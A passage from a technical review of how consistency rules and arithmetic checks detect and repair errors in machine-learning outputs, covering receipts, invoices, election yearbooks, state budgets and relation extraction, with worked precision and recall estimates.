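On test photographs of indoor scenes, the energy had a correlation of 0.67 with the true error. If the relationship is roughly linear, the energy accounts for about 45% of the variation in error (0.67² ≈ 0.45). High energy is therefore a useful warning sign, but photographs with low energy can still have large errors.

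The energy was better at detecting unfamiliar types of image. The researchers mixed the indoor photographs with outdoor driving scenes and images from the video game Doom. When a familiar image was paired with an unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar one had the higher energy about 95% of the time. An existing method for detecting unusual images scored 51%, barely better than guessing.

Calculating the energy for a new photograph doesn't require the correct values, but training the networks did. The main dataset had 4 million images with measurements for every property. Zamir and colleagues worked mainly with properties that have a value at every pixel, and left classification largely untested. A single label contains far less information than a map of distances, so converting one label into another may work much less well.

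The networks in this experiment had been trained to agree. Such training can make errors harder to detect, as it did for Gorbett and colleagues' probes, but here disagreement still tracked error fairly well. Zamir and colleagues suggest that the different routes to the same property fail in different ways on difficult images. Training for agreement didn't always improve accuracy. On one set of test images, it reduced the error in surface directions by about 3% and the error in distance by 18%, but on another, it slightly increased the error in surface directions. *Taskology* (2020), which trained networks for distance, object outlines and camera motion to agree, also warns that consistency contributes to correctness but doesn't guarantee it.

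### Learning the rules from mistakes

Writing rules by hand takes work, and people may not know which labels exclude each other. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) learned such rules from a classifier's mistakes. The classifier gives each picture a coarse label and a fine one, such as "tank" and "T-72", and the method is not given the fact that a T-72 is a tank.

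For each label, it collects conditions that might signal an error. When the classifier answers "tank", one condition might be that its fine label is "2S19-MSTA", which is a self-propelled gun. Others come from a second classifier, or from small models that each recognise a single label. The method then selects the group of conditions with the highest F-score for detecting errors:

- F-score = 2 × errors flagged / (all flags + all errors)

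Suppose the classifier answers "tank" for 100 training pictures and is wrong about 20. The condition "2S19-MSTA" flags 10 pictures, of which 9 are errors, so the F-score is 18/30, or 60%. Another condition flags 8 more, of which 5 are errors, and raises the score to 28/38, or 74%. A third flags 10 more, of which only one is an error. Adding this condition would lower the score to 30/48, or 63%, so the method leaves it out.

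The selected conditions that compare a coarse label with a fine one imply a hierarchy of labels. If "2S19-MSTA" signals an error in "tank", then "2S19-MSTA" probably doesn't belong under "tank". Kricheli and colleagues found that the method recovered most of the true hierarchy.

This approach needs labelled data to train the classifier and its helpers, and again to count the classifier's mistakes. Only the last step, applying the finished rules to new pictures, needs no labels.

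The rules detected errors somewhat better than a neural network trained for the same purpose, with F-scores of 83%, 78% and 66% on three datasets, against 80%, 69% and 64%. But contradictions between coarse and fine labels can explain only a small part of this success:

| Dataset | Wrong fine labels | Contradictory records | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 45.65% | 7.77% | 17% |
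| ImageNet50 | 14.24% | 1.19% | 8% |
| OpenImage36 | 42.32% | 3.02% | 7% |

The last column divides the number of contradictory records by the number of wrong fine labels, assuming that every contradictory record is wrong. Even under that assumption, contradictions would reveal at most 17% of the wrong records. A classifier that mistakes a T-72 for a T-80 still has the right coarse label, so the two labels don't conflict. Conditions involving the additional models must have detected most of the errors that were found.

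The learned rules also helped in retraining. On the military vehicle dataset, the share of correct fine labels rose from 54.35% to 62.43%, and contradictory records fell from 7.77% to 5.37%. On the other two datasets, the gains were 0.5 and 2.4 points.

Rules can also be learned from correct answers alone. In *An Integer Linear Programming Framework for Mining Constraints from Data*, Meng and Chang (2021) look for equations that hold in every labelled example, and use them to recover label hierarchies and the rules of Sudoku. An equation might hold in every example by luck. If it is true of a share p of all items, the chance that it holds in M independent examples and then fails in the next is pᴹ(1 − p), which is always less than 1/(eM), where e is about 2.718. With 1,000 examples, this chance is below 0.04%, but a program that tests thousands of possible equations will still find some false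 ones. The examples must also resemble the cases in which people will use the rule, and "a cyclist cannot brake" fails because its examples do not.

### Newer models that answer questions about pictures

Contradictions can be far more common when a general vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, chooses the labels. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) asked such models to classify a picture at several levels, for example as a vertebrate, a fish and an anemone fish. Each level was a separate question with four options, and the wrong options were the ones that most resembled the picture.

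GPT-4o chose the right species for 62.95% of plants but got all the levels right for only 35.53%. For the remaining 27.42%, it knew the species but placed it in at least one wrong broader group. Since the species determines all the broader groups, each of these records contradicts itself. This gives a minimum for the recall of a consistency check, because 64.47% of the records were wrong and at least 27.42% were contradictory:

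| Model and pictures | Finest label right | All levels right | Recall of a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plants | 62.95% | 35.53% | at least 43% |
| GPT-4o, birds | 87.25% | 81.96% | at least 29% |
| GPT-4o, artefacts | 86.05% | 27.57% | at least 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, plants | 42.59% | 19.22% | at least 29% |

These figures are much higher than the limits of 7–17% for Kricheli and colleagues' classifiers. The plants are classified at six levels instead of two, so there are more chances for a contradiction. The models also answered each question separately, so they could not make each answer consistent with earlier ones. A model that fills in all the levels of one record at once might contradict itself less, without necessarily recognising more plants.

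For over a quarter of the plants, the species was correct and the broad label was wrong, so changing the species to match the broad label would have introduced an error. In Kricheli and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, the broad label was the safer one. Tan and colleagues trace the problem in open models largely to the language model, which often lacks information about which groups a species belongs to. Better prompts made little difference.

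*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) includes results for models newer than GPT-4o on a simpler test, in which a model judges a statement about a picture and then its negation. A model contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to both, which happens half the time with random guessing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted themselves in fewer than 10% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 87% of pairs despite good results on the benchmark overall, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B did so in all of them because it gave the same answer whatever the picture showed.

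A contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, and a consistent pair contains either none or two. Qwen's error rate on these pairs must therefore be 50%. Where Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 87% of pairs, its error rate must be at least 43.5%. If a model contradicts itself in 10% of pairs, its error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

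## Arithmetic checks on receipts, invoices and public accounts

The strongest rules for receipts, invoices and public accounts check sums, since unrelated misreadings rarely cancel out. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) tested such rules on receipts with an answer key in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*. We can use their results to calculate the check's recall and precision, which the benchmarks for structured output don't report.

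### A labelled test on receipts

The schema has 53 fields on three levels: the receipt as a whole, its line items, and any sub-items, such as a topping listed under a pizza. Rules link the amounts within and between levels. For example, the line items should add up to the net total, and the net total plus tax should equal the gross total.

Hemmer and colleagues used two public collections of receipts, CORD, which comes from Indonesia, and SROIE. The existing labels were too vague for arithmetic. In CORD, a "total price" might or might not include tax. One person therefore relabelled both collections to fit the new schema. Each output of a model then had to pass three filters:

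1. **Syntax.** The output must be valid JSON and contain every field in the schema, though a field may be empty.
2. **Presence in the source text.** Every value must appear word for word in the text that separate character-recognition software found on the receipt. This is meant to remove invented values.
3. **Arithmetic.** A program converts the values to numbers, calculates any missing ones that follow from the others, and tests every rule for which it has all the values. The two sides of an equation may differ by 0.5%.

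The tolerance allows for rounding, but on a total of 1,440 it also lets through errors of up to about 7.

The table shows the results for Pixtral-12B, a fairly small model from 2024 that was not trained on these receipts. The last column gives the published percentages as counts.

| Pixtral-12B on CORD, per 100 receipts | Receipts left | F-score | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 69.0 | 2 |
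| Syntax | 100 | 69.0 | 2 |
| Syntax and presence in the text | 83 | 70.3 | 2 |
| All three filters | 44 | 74.0 | 2 |

The filters raised the F-score by five points and removed more than half of the receipts. All 56 rejected records had errors, but so did 42 of the 44 that passed, so only 4.5% of the records that passed were correct in every field. On SROIE, whose receipts have more complicated taxes and more unrelated text, 19.9% of the records passed and none of them was fully correct.

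### How missing fields let a record pass

Many wrong records passed because the program skips any rule for which it lacks a value. Suppose a receipt lists two items at 30,000 and 15,000 rupiah and prints a subtotal of 45,000. The character-recognition software misreads the second item as 16,000, and the model copies the mistake. If the model also returns the printed subtotal, the check flags the record because the items add up to 46,000 instead of 45,000. If the model leaves the subtotal out, the program calculates 46,000 from the items, so the rule holds automatically.

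Hemmer and colleagues note that the more fields a model tries to extract, the more likely it is to break a rule. The check therefore favours incomplete records, and a company that compared two systems by their contradiction rates could choose the one that leaves more out. The check does require at least one line item and either a net or a gross total, but a record can meet both conditions and still give the program nothing to compare. It would be safer to count how many rules the program actually tested on each record and to treat a record as unchecked if it tested none.

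### Precision and recall

A model that gets 98% of receipts wrong is not a realistic test for a check, since almost any flag will be correct. Hemmer and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Ministral-8B, on the corrected answer keys. It got 74% of the CORD test receipts fully right. Of its records, 85% passed the arithmetic check, and 83.5% of those were fully right. These percentages imply the following counts per 100 receipts, which the paper itself does not give:

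| | Wrong records | Correct records | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Passes | 14 | 71 | 85 |
| All | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The check's precision is 12/15, or 80%, and its recall is 12/26, or 46%. The other two filters rejected nothing here, so these figures reflect only the arithmetic check. A record that passes has a 16% chance of being wrong (14/85), compared with 26% before the check.

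The recall estimate is rough because it is based on only 26 wrong records, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 30% and 65%. A record also counts as wrong even if its only error is a misspelled item name, which arithmetic checks can't detect, so recall for wrong amounts alone is probably higher.

The same training worked less well on SROIE, where the model got only 17% of receipts fully right. The published percentages fit a test set of 332 receipts, of which 203 reached the arithmetic check. The check rejected 49 records, 48 of which were wrong, so its precision was 98%. But 163 of the 203 records were wrong, so its recall was only 29%.

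The two precision figures are hard to compare because the datasets had different error rates. On SROIE, 80% of the 203 records were wrong, so choosing records at random would already have had a precision of 80%. On CORD, random choice would have had a precision of 26%, so the check's 80% there is a much bigger improvement over chance.

### Keeping only the consistent records

A check can also be used to choose among several answers from a model. Hemmer and colleagues generated up to 16 answers per receipt with Pixtral-12B and kept one that passed the check. When several passed, they kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. With 16 answers, 83 of 100 CORD receipts had a record that passed, compared with 44 when the model answered once, but the number of fully correct records among them rose only from 2 to 3. Almost all of the additional passing records were wrong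 in some field and were no longer flagged.

The researchers also used Pixtral's outputs to train other models, once with all the outputs and once with only those that had passed the checks. On CORD, Ministral-8B reached an F-score of 77.4 with the filtered data, against 69.7 with the unfiltered data. Two other models gained 2.0 and 3.4 points. Nobody had to label data to get these gains, only write the schema and its rules.

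But training on filtered data also reduced the share of wrong records that the check could find. The share of Ministral's records that broke a rule fell from 38% to 19%, while the share that was fully correct rose only from 5% to 6%. Contradictions could therefore reveal at most 40% of the wrong records with the unfiltered data (38 of every 95) and 20% with the filtered data (19 of every 94). Gorbett and colleagues' probes showed the same pattern.

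### False alarms from imperfect receipts

The three false alarms among the CORD receipts have a simple explanation. A record that is right in every field has the same amounts as the answer key, so it can only break a rule if the answer key breaks it too. Even after the corrections, 3.5% of the answer keys for CORD and 4.5% of those for SROIE still break at least one rule. Hemmer and colleagues give four reasons, starting with the most common:

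- **Number formats.** On an Indonesian receipt, "45.000" usually means forty-five thousand, but a program may read it as forty-five.
- **Gaps in the schema.** For example, a receipt may state a discount as a percentage without giving the amount, and the schema can't represent this.
- **Unreadable print.** A figure needed for the sum may have faded, or the photograph may have cut it off.
- **Wrong arithmetic.** Some receipts simply don't add up, or they round too heavily.

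Only the last of these is the seller's mistake. Better number parsing and a larger schema could remove many of the other false alarms.

The answer keys may also contain errors, because the annotator looked for mistakes partly by running the same rules, which can't detect wrong values that still add up. If a model correctly reads a receipt whose key has such an error, the model's record counts as wrong, and the check appears to have missed an error. The true recall may therefore be slightly higher than 46%.

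### Printed tables with mistakes of their own

In old public records, the document itself can cause most of the contradictions. In *TableVision*, Zhou and Snyder (2026) used Claude models to read election returns from Wisconsin's official yearbooks. Each column lists one candidate's votes in one county, with a row for each town or ward and a printed total at the bottom. Votes are whole numbers, so the check requires the rows to add up to exactly the printed total.

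Of 2,201 columns, 2,042 added up exactly and 159 did not. For 118 of those 159, about three quarters, a second reading confirmed every figure on the page, so the mistake was in the book. The researchers withheld the other 41. Zhou and Snyder could look up the official county result for 35 of the 118, and in all 35 the printed total was right but the rows did not add up to it.

The rate of these mistakes also varied a lot between books. In the volume with the 1924 primary, 13% of the columns contained one, compared with 3% in the four volumes on general elections. The lower bound on wrong records requires an estimate of how many true records break a rule, and an estimate from one set of documents may be far off for another, even if the same office published both.

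A benchmark that starts from documents that add up can't measure how often a faulty original would cause a false alarm. *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can find errors in companies' financial statements, has this limitation because all 43 of its error-free statements satisfy the basic accounting rules, for instance that assets equal liabilities plus equity. It contains 1,942 artificial errors, each in a single line. Its detection scores exclude 119 that the statements give too little information to reveal, although a real set of accounts would include errors like these.

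### Long sums and short sums

A column with more rows is more likely to fail. If each figure has a chance θ of being wrong, in the book or in the reading, and errors are independent, then for a column of R rows

- chance of at least one wrong figure = 1 − (1 − θ)ᴿ

For the general elections, Zhou and Snyder estimate θ at 1.1 per 1,000 figures. By this formula, about 5% of columns with 47 rows should contain an error, and about 53% of those with 693 rows. The actual failure rates were similar. None of the 72 columns with at most 15 rows failed, but 58% of the 24 Milwaukee County columns, which had 375 to 693 rows, did.

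When a sum over 693 rows fails, a reviewer has little idea where to look, and Hamming's warning about long messages applies to long columns too. Zhou and Snyder therefore recommend checking shorter blocks where the book prints subtotals. If confirming one total takes as much work as reviewing one figure, the best length for a single level of blocks is roughly 1/√θ rows, or about 30 here.

Many bank statements print a new balance after every transaction, so each row can be checked separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) includes a made-up statement in which the balance is 2,610,250 rupees before the payroll, the payroll is −480,000, and the balance afterwards is 2,130,250. If a system drops the minus sign, the calculated balance is 3,090,250 instead of the printed 2,130,250, and the check fails at that row. The discrepancy of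 960,000 is twice the payroll, which suggests that the sign is wrong and the digits are right.

A set of failures can also point to a missing row. When an extraction skips a line, each column's sum falls short by the number of votes that line had in that column. In an Iowa register from 1894, three of Delaware County's columns were short by 38, 3 and 71 votes. Those were the numbers on the line for Union township, which the software had mistaken for a heading.

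If a program fills in a missing figure by subtracting the others from the total, the total can no longer be used to check the others. In Polk County's returns for 1916, one figure was illegible, and the other 75 added up to 12,354 against a printed total of 12,621. If everything else was right, the missing figure was 267. Zhou and Snyder left it blank, because writing 267 would have made the column add up even if some of the other 75 figures had been misread. The same problem arises when the receipt program calculates a missing subtotal, because the sum then holds whether or not the other figures are correct.

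### When a sum catches almost everything

On three badly scanned pages of Iowa returns from 1888, Zhou and Snyder compared the check with a careful transcription. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 67 of 77 columns completely right. The check accepted 51 columns, all correct, and rejected 26, including all 10 wrong ones, for a recall of 100%. The other 16 rejected columns were correct, so its precision was only 38%. Most of these false alarms came from a county whose table began on the previous page, so its printed totals included rows from that page.

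The recall is much higher than on the receipts for two reasons. Every figure in a column enters the sum, whereas a receipt has item names and other fields that no rule covers. The check also runs only on complete columns and requires an exact match, so an output can't pass with figures missing or with a sum that is merely close to the total. The test is small, though, and the researchers used the printed totals to verify their own transcription.

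The check was useless for software that could barely read the pages. Four open-source programs got no column right on these scans. Across all the settings the researchers tried, 23 of the programs' columns added up, but all 23 were wrong. In 16 of them, the figure at the bottom was not the printed total. When nearly every record is wrong, the few that pass probably do so by coincidence.

Passing the sum check was much stronger evidence of accuracy in the Wisconsin books, where the readings were good. Official results were available for 934 of the accepted columns, and the sum matched the official result in 933. This confirms the county totals but not the individual rows, since swapping two towns' votes doesn't change the sum. In another test, a student typist entered six figures in the wrong rows of a column, and the column still added up.

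### State budgets without an answer key

Many organisations want to extract data from documents that nobody has transcribed. The 2020–21 budget of the Indian state of Karnataka fills seven volumes with more than 1,000 pages of tables, published as PDFs. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the volumes page by page, with the previous page's data as context. They had no answer key, so to check the results they relied on the budget's own structure, which divides spending into nested categories and prints totals at each level.

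They ran two kinds of numerical check. One adds up the amounts in the lowest-level categories and compares the sum with the total printed in the same table. The other compares a total that appears in two different tables. Added up over the seven volumes, the results are:

| Check | Number of checks | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum within a table | 1,634 | 1,304 | 80% |
| Same total in two tables | 677 | 648 | 96% |
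| All | 2,311 | 1,952 | 84% |

Sums failed more often in every volume. This is expected because a sum depends on many more numbers, and the program also has to match rows to the right totals. Merged cells and inconsistent spacing made the model confuse some rows with headings or totals.

When a check fails, the pipeline reports where. For the line "Total 09" on page 3 of the first volume, for example, the failure report gives a separate result for each of the four columns of amounts. The accounts for 2018–19 and the budget for 2020–21 match, but the original and revised budgets for 2019–20 do not. A reviewer only has to compare those two columns of one block with the PDF, and can skip this if the analysis doesn't use the 2019–20 figures. Locating failures is probably the most useful thing about the method, because a reviewer can look up 359 failures instead of reading 1,000 pages of tables,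 which would be impractical.

### Why a pass rate is not an accuracy

The pass rate may be far below or far above the share of correct numbers, so it can't measure accuracy, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe their checks as a way to do so without an answer key.

The pass rate can understate the accuracy of an extraction because one wrong number makes a whole check fail. A block with five rows and a total in each of four columns contains 24 numbers. If each number has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 24 are right only 79% of the time. A comparison of two totals in four columns involves eight numbers, which are all right 92% of the time. An extraction with 99% of its numbers correct could therefore produce pass rates similar to those in Karnataka. Mistakes in the budget itself would lower the pass rate further.

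Accuracy estimated from these sums can also be too high. If the model shifts every amount in a table by one column, the budget for one year appears as the accounts for another, and all the sums still hold. The raw output did contain shifted columns, and the researchers wrote a cleaning program to realign them. The sums also don't show whether the model attached the right name to each category.

The same study also ran a check that ignores the numbers and compares the hierarchies of categories that the model extracted from different tables. In the fifth volume, 97% of these hierarchies matched, the highest share of any volume, but only 81% of the numerical checks passed, which was among the lowest. In the second volume, only 74% of the hierarchies matched, the lowest share, although 87% of the numerical checks passed. If both rates measured the accuracy of the extraction, they should at least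 rank the volumes in a similar order.

A reasonable estimate of accuracy would require comparing a few hundred randomly chosen numbers with the PDF, including some from blocks that passed.

### Pass rates and field accuracy on invoices

Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues (2025), in *Invoice Information Extraction*, annotated 102 invoices by hand and compared LlamaExtractor, which uses a language model, with Docling, which mainly analyses page layout. One of the study's rules required the net amount, tax and any rounding adjustment to add up to the gross amount.

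| Tool | Checks passed | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtractor | 93% | 94% |
| Docling | 80% | 63% |

The pass rate is a poor substitute for accuracy, although the two figures are nearly equal for LlamaExtractor. Docling's pass rate is 13 points lower than LlamaExtractor's, but its accuracy is 31 points lower. The checks ranked the two tools correctly but understated the difference in their accuracy.

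The details suggest that the checks missed many wrong amounts. Docling got the net amount right on only about 60% of the invoices. If 20% of the invoices failed the sum rule, the same rate as for the checks overall, then at least half of the invoices with a wrong net amount passed it. Missing values may partly explain this, because Docling often left line items incomplete. Yashwant and colleagues don't report how many of the wrongly extracted invoices failed a check, so the recall can't be calculated directly.

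### Checks in working pipelines

Programmers wrote Kang and colleagues' model assertions by hand. Shankar and colleagues' *SPADE* (2024) proposed a way to generate data-quality checks automatically for language-model pipelines. The financial pipelines described since then mostly use a handful of fixed rules, and few of their developers have measured how much the rules help.

*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a system that had processed 926 business documents by January 2026. The system checks whether the subtotal plus tax equals the total, whether the line items match the totals, whether the invoice date precedes the due date, and whether the VAT rate is legal. On a sample of 100 documents, the share that the system got fully right rose from 90.0% to 92.5% when the developers added these checks together with automatic changes to the prompts. Human reviewers then raised it to 98.5%.

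It seems risky that the system raises its confidence in the amounts to near certainty when they pass the checks, even if the language model was unsure. Documents go to a reviewer if they fail a check or if the confidence is below a threshold, typically 80–90%, so passing makes a review much less likely. On the CORD receipts, a record that passed had only an 84% chance of being fully right. The amounts in a sum are probably more reliable than a whole record, but they also add up if the system takes all of them from the wrong part of the page. Lonkar recommends reporting the result of a check separately from the extracted value, so that a coincidental match can't hide a value with no support in the document.

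At the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, found that rules added little to the other signals in their system for estimating whether an extracted field is correct. The system combines 34 signals, including the value's position on the page, agreement with a second model, and whether the net amount and tax add up to the gross amount. The two models they tested got only 52% and 54% of the fields right on real invoices, so there were many errors to find. Jin and colleagues explain that the rules helped little because the wrong values were well-formed and the documents contained no identifiers with check digits, such as international bank account numbers.

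The choice of fields probably also affects how many errors the check can detect. The rule for the total uses only 3 of the 19 field types on the real invoices. The advertising orders in the same study have just one amount each, so there is nothing to add up. The researchers describe a model confusing the sender of an invoice with the recipient, and the time of printing with the date of issue, neither of which a sum could have exposed. The prompt also told the models that the gross amount equals the net amount plus tax. This may have helped them choose the right figures, but it may also have encouraged them to return amounts that add up, which would make the check less informative.

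Checks can still be worthwhile when they take almost no effort to run and a person examines the flags. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes software for a wealth manager that receives statements from many banks. A language model writes an extraction program for each bank's layout, and that program reads every later statement without the model. A check flags any holding whose stated value differs from the quantity times the price. Before anything enters the client's portfolio, a person compares the sum of the holdings in each account with the total printed on the statement.

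The extraction program has to tell holdings from subtotals, or it would count some amounts twice. The instructions tell the model to recognise a holding by its position in the table and its securities number, because a search for the word "total" could mistake a client's shares in TotalEnergies for a subtotal. Pawlak and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors get past the checks.

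## Experiments that use contradictions to correct outputs

In most of the pipelines described so far, flagged records go to a person. Several research groups have tried to automate the correction instead, either by returning the record to the language model with a note about the broken rule or by having a program change the record without using the model. Both methods can remove nearly all contradictions, but the corrected records are not always more accurate.

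### The feedback loop

Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, describes a typical loop for medical records:

1. The model reads a description of a patient and fills in the record.
2. A program checks the record and lists each problem with the field and the rule it breaks.
3. If the list is empty, the program accepts the record.
4. Otherwise, the model gets the description, its own record and the list, and writes a new record.
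5. The program checks again. After three failed revisions, it gives up, and Shen proposes that a person should take over.

Shen's rules each check a single field, for example whether the dosing frequency is one of seven permitted abbreviations, but the loop works the same way for rules across fields. With three small models and 320 constructed cases, the share of records that passed rose from 89.0% to 99.0%. Many of the original problems, such as "BD" instead of "BID" (both mean twice a day), would not have misled a doctor. Shen did not measure whether the diagnoses were right, so the result only shows that models can usually satisfy a check when told what is wrong.

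The wording of the feedback matters a lot. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), two models planned moves in 50 short text adventures, and a program rejected plans that contained an impossible command. When the program reported only the number of the impossible command, one model won 14 games. When it also quoted the command, the model won 18. When it also listed the commands that were possible at that point, the model won 35 or 36, depending on the format. The other model won 8, 9 and 29 games with these three kinds of feedback, respectively.

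A program could offer similar alternatives for an invoice. If the record has 1,200 net, 240 tax and a total of 1,400, the total could be 1,440, the net amount 1,160 or the tax 200. The sum rule accepts all three corrections, but only one matches the invoice, whereas any plan that wins a game is a good plan. Listing the alternatives may also make it easier for the model to satisfy the rule without rechecking the scan.

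The loop also doesn't correct errors that the check misses. In a small programming test by Ray and Goyal, a model's first answers to all 15 tasks passed the visible check, so the loop never triggered a revision, even though one of the answers was wrong.

### Automatic completion

The alternative is a program that adds whatever the rules imply. If a record lists Anna as married to Ben, the program adds that Ben is married to Anna. If an invoice record has a net amount of 1,200 and a tax of 240 but no total, the program fills in 1,440. It continues until the rules imply nothing new. The program needs no further calls to the model and always gives the same result.

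Completion can fill in a missing value, but when existing values conflict, a method has to choose which one to change. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) describes a program that makes this choice for synthetic tables, which companies use for testing when real records are scarce or confidential. For each equation, such as subtotal = unit price × quantity, the program selects one column and recalculates it from the others. Because one repair can break another rule, it applies the equations first, then leaves those columns unchanged while it enforces limits, such as the rule that delivery can't precede the order.

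Afterwards, Zhao and colleagues found no violations of any rule they had kept. But a synthetic order has no true subtotal, so any realistic and consistent value is acceptable. Changing the wrong field on an invoice, which does have a true total, adds an error, as it did on the two-page invoice.

### A comparison on relation extraction

Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, tested both methods on relation extraction. The model reads a document and lists the relations between the people, places and organisations in it, for example that the town of Monson is located in Maine. The list plays the role of the record. Sun used five classes of rule:

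- **Symmetry:** if A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse.
- **Inversion:** if A is B's father, then B is A's child.
- **Composition:** if a place is in a city and the city is in a country, then the place is in that country.
- **Implication:** if A is the capital of B, then A is located in B.
- **Single value:** a place lies in at most one country.

Sun's consistency score is

- consistency = 1 − (number of times a rule is broken / number of times a rule applies)

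This score is one minus Li and colleagues' conditional violation rate, except that it counts rule applications instead of records. When GPT-5.2 read 998 documents once, without feedback, the rules that require a further fact applied 347 times to its lists. The required fact was missing 314 times, so the score was 0.095. No such rule applied in 85% of the documents. Sun scores single-value rules separately.

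For DocRED, a collection of labelled Wikipedia passages, Sun took 103 candidate rules from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Sun kept the ten rules that applied at least 20 times in the test documents' answer key and held at least half the time in both that key and the training key. For DWIE, a collection of news articles, Sun used 25 rules that its creators had published. Sun also added single-value rules for both collections.

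A threshold of 50% seems low for rules that should always hold. One of the ten rules is that if A follows B in a series, B is followed by A. This is true by definition, but it held only 67% of the time in DocRED's test key because the annotators had often recorded only one of the two facts.

### Auditing the answer key

Gaps in an answer key affect the score of any repair. If the key contains only one direction of a marriage, a model that adds the other direction loses points for a true fact. Sun therefore applied the rules to the keys themselves and calculated

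- closure gap = implied facts missing from the key / facts in the key

The gap was 1.71% for DocRED and 0.55% for DWIE. For Re-DocRED, a later revision of the DocRED key by other researchers, it was 0.257% on the same 998 documents.

The gap of 1.71% is only a minimum, like the share of contradictory records. DocRED's key has 12,275 facts for these documents, so the rules revealed about 210 missing ones. The revision added 22,754, which means the audit revealed roughly 1% of the missing facts. The rules could have derived only 6.8% of the facts that the revisers added.

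Sun suggests running this audit before deciding whether to use consistency repair. The advice is based on three answer keys, and the gaps for DocRED and DWIE are not comparable because their rules differ. It is therefore unclear how small the gap needs to be.

### The ranking reversed

In the feedback loop on DocRED, GPT-5.2 first received the rules in its prompt. A program then reported each broken rule, the facts that triggered it and the missing fact, and the model had up to three rounds to revise its list. Sun compared this loop with three published methods in which a model reviews its own answer without an outside check, including Self-Refine and Reflexion. The F-scores, which run from 0 to 1, combine the share of the model's facts that are in the key with the share of the key's facts that the model found.

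| GPT-5.2 | Consistency | F-score, DocRED | F-score, Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.095 | 0.298 | 0.286 |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.588 | 0.304 | 0.288 |
| Rules and feedback | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| Self-Refine | 0.073 | 0.329 | 0.272 |
| Reflexion | 0.090 | 0.327 | 0.277 |

Feedback made the lists perfectly consistent, but the F-score on DocRED fell slightly, from 0.298 to 0.294, and Self-Refine scored much higher. When Sun scored the same lists against Re-DocRED, feedback scored highest and Self-Refine fell below the single pass. However, feedback's lead over the single pass was small and not statistically significant after Sun corrected for multiple comparisons.

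The reversal comes mainly from deletions. Self-Refine removed about 7,000 facts from its first lists. Only 14% of them were true according to DocRED's key, so removing them looked like an improvement, but 31% were true according to Re-DocRED. Nearly half of Self-Refine's gain on DocRED arose only because, in the second pass, the model more often wrote names in a form that the scoring software recognised.

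Perfect consistency had so little effect partly because the rules apply to few of the facts. Of the 15,290 facts in the final lists, only 359 were required by the rules and added by the loop, and 155 of those are in Re-DocRED's answer key. A required fact is also only as reliable as the fact that triggered the rule. If the model wrongly names A as B's father, the rule requires it to add that B is A's child, which is also false. With a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, consistency rose from about 0.02 to 0.95 while the F-score changed by at most 0.012.

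### Completion beat feedback on news articles

The methods did better on the 200 test documents from DWIE:

| GPT-5.2 on DWIE | F-score |
|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.671 |
| Single pass, then automatic completion | 0.711 |
| Rules and feedback | 0.644 |
| Rules, feedback and written reasoning | 0.694 |
| Self-Refine | 0.647 |

Automatic completion was the best method and the cheapest. It added no cost to the single pass, so a run cost $2.16, compared with $7.85 for the best version of the feedback loop. Completion scored higher than that loop in all three repetitions, averaging 0.710 against 0.692, although this difference also missed Sun's strict threshold for significance. Feedback without written reasoning did worse than the single pass, because asking for an extra field with a consistency check lowered the quality of the first list and the loop made up only part of the loss.

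In the main run, completion added 344 facts, of which 254 were in the key. The added facts were about as accurate as the model's own.

However, completion can raise the score without finding or correcting any false statements. Thirteen of DWIE's 25 rules are implications, many of which connect a specific relation with a more general one. For instance, a country's head of state is also its "agent", a broader category for officials. A model that returns only "head of state" loses points for the missing general relation, and completion recovers them by adding it. The added facts follow from the original list and the rules, so adding them is useful mainly when the accounting software or database needs every field filled in.

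### Missing facts and forbidden pairs

Missing facts can lower a consistency score, so GPT-5.2's score of 0.095 doesn't mean that it contradicted itself 90% of the time. If a list says that Anna is married to Ben and omits that Ben is married to Anna, the list is incomplete, but everything in it can be true. If a list places one town in two countries, at least one of those facts must be false. Only single-value rules produce strict contradictions of this kind. The lower bound on wrong records applies to false values only when a rule forbids a combination.

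This depends on what an omission means. In the road videos, a missing label counts as "no", so a box with no labels does contradict the rules. In a list of relations, an omission may mean only that the model didn't mention the fact.

Strict contradictions were rare in Sun's experiments. Enforcing the single-value rules deleted only two facts across eight runs of GPT-5.2 on DWIE. On DocRED, Sun enforced only three of the 18 single-value rules because many apparent conflicts were harmless. For example, a list might give one date as both "1953" and "March 1953". The study provides good evidence about filling gaps, but very little about whether models can resolve real contradictions.

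### Linked fields in cancer reports

Strict contradictions are easier to find in medicine. *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (Huang, Nezafati and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from colorectal cancer. When a surgeon removes a tumour, a pathologist examines the margins, the edges of the removed tissue. A record contradicts itself if it states both that the cancer reaches a margin and that the closest margin is 0.3 cm away.

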